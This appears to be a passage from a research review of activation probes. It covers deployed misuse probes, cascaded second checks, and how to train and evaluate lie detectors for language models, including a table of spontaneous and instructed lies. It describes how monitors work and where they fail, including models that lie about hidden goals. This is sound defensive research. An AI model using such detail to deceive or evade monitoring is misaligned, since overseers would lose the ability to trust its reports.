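Several developers now use probes in products, but mainly to detect dangerous requests and content. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes work at Google DeepMind that informed the deployment of probes to detect cyber misuse in Gemini. If a prompt's probe score is very low or very high, the prompt is classified by that score alone, and a language model examines only the prompts in between. In the paper's tests, this combination missed fewer attacks than the language model alone, while using the language model on less than 10% of prompts. Probes trained on short prompts did not generalise well to long ones.

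Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a similar arrangement, in which a first check that uses little compute passes suspicious exchanges to a more accurate one instead of refusing them. It also reports that combining linear probes with separate classifiers improved performance. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that activation classifiers monitor two of its three models for signs of harmful content. If they find any, the system pauses the answer while a separate check determines whether to block it.

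A second check can greatly reduce the number of false alarms. Suppose it confirms 90% of the real cases and only 1% of the false alarms. In the example above, it would keep about 85 of the 94 real cases and 30 of the 2,997 false alarms, so about 74% of the remaining alarms would be correct.

A good second check is harder to find for lies. A language model can read a request and decide whether it is dangerous, but it cannot tell from the text whether a model that denies having a hidden goal is lying. The second check would need other evidence, such as that model's reasoning or its behaviour in situations where the goal would matter, and its errors would have to be largely independent of the probe's.

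Practical problems still keep even misuse probes from wide adoption, according to *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026). One is the overhead of scoring every token when the probe is not part of the software that runs the model. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* lists probing among several methods that developers use together. It warns that these methods rely on properties of current systems that future systems may lack, such as internal representations that people can interpret.

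### Checks for a lie detector

The evidence on task frames suggests training and testing a detector on claims presented to the model in the same way as they will be in use. If the detector will read answers as the model writes them, the test should use answers that the model generated. If it will rely on a follow-up question, the training data should include that question and the reply. Bhandari and colleagues' probes had learned to read a verdict after the answer, and they lost much of their accuracy when there was no verdict.

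The data should also include cases where the truth and the prescribed answer differ, as in Jayabahu's mixed training. For lies, this means separating what the model does from what the prompt asks for:

| | Model answers honestly | Model lies |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt calls for honesty | ordinary answer | spontaneous lie |
| Prompt calls for a lie | refusal to lie | instructed lie |

A probe trained only on ordinary answers and instructed lies can succeed by detecting the instruction in the prompt. Adding uninstructed lies and truthful answers given despite an instruction to lie prevents this, but these examples are harder to collect because models seldom produce them on demand. The test should also include honest mistakes, because a detector that flags them is measuring whether answers are correct rather than whether the model is lying.

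Researchers should compare layers in every frame and choose one using data that is not in the final test. A layer that works for honest answers can give inverted results for deceptive ones, so the comparison has to include both. According to studies that Jayabahu reviews, further training can also degrade a probe that it does not target, so developers need to retest the probe after they update a model.

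Reports should give results separately for each kind of lie, because an average such as Natarajan and colleagues' 0.689 can combine a nearly perfect result with an inverted one. For each kind, they should include the AUROC, the recall at a cutoff chosen in advance, and the false-positive rate per conversation. They should also state how well simply asking the model works.
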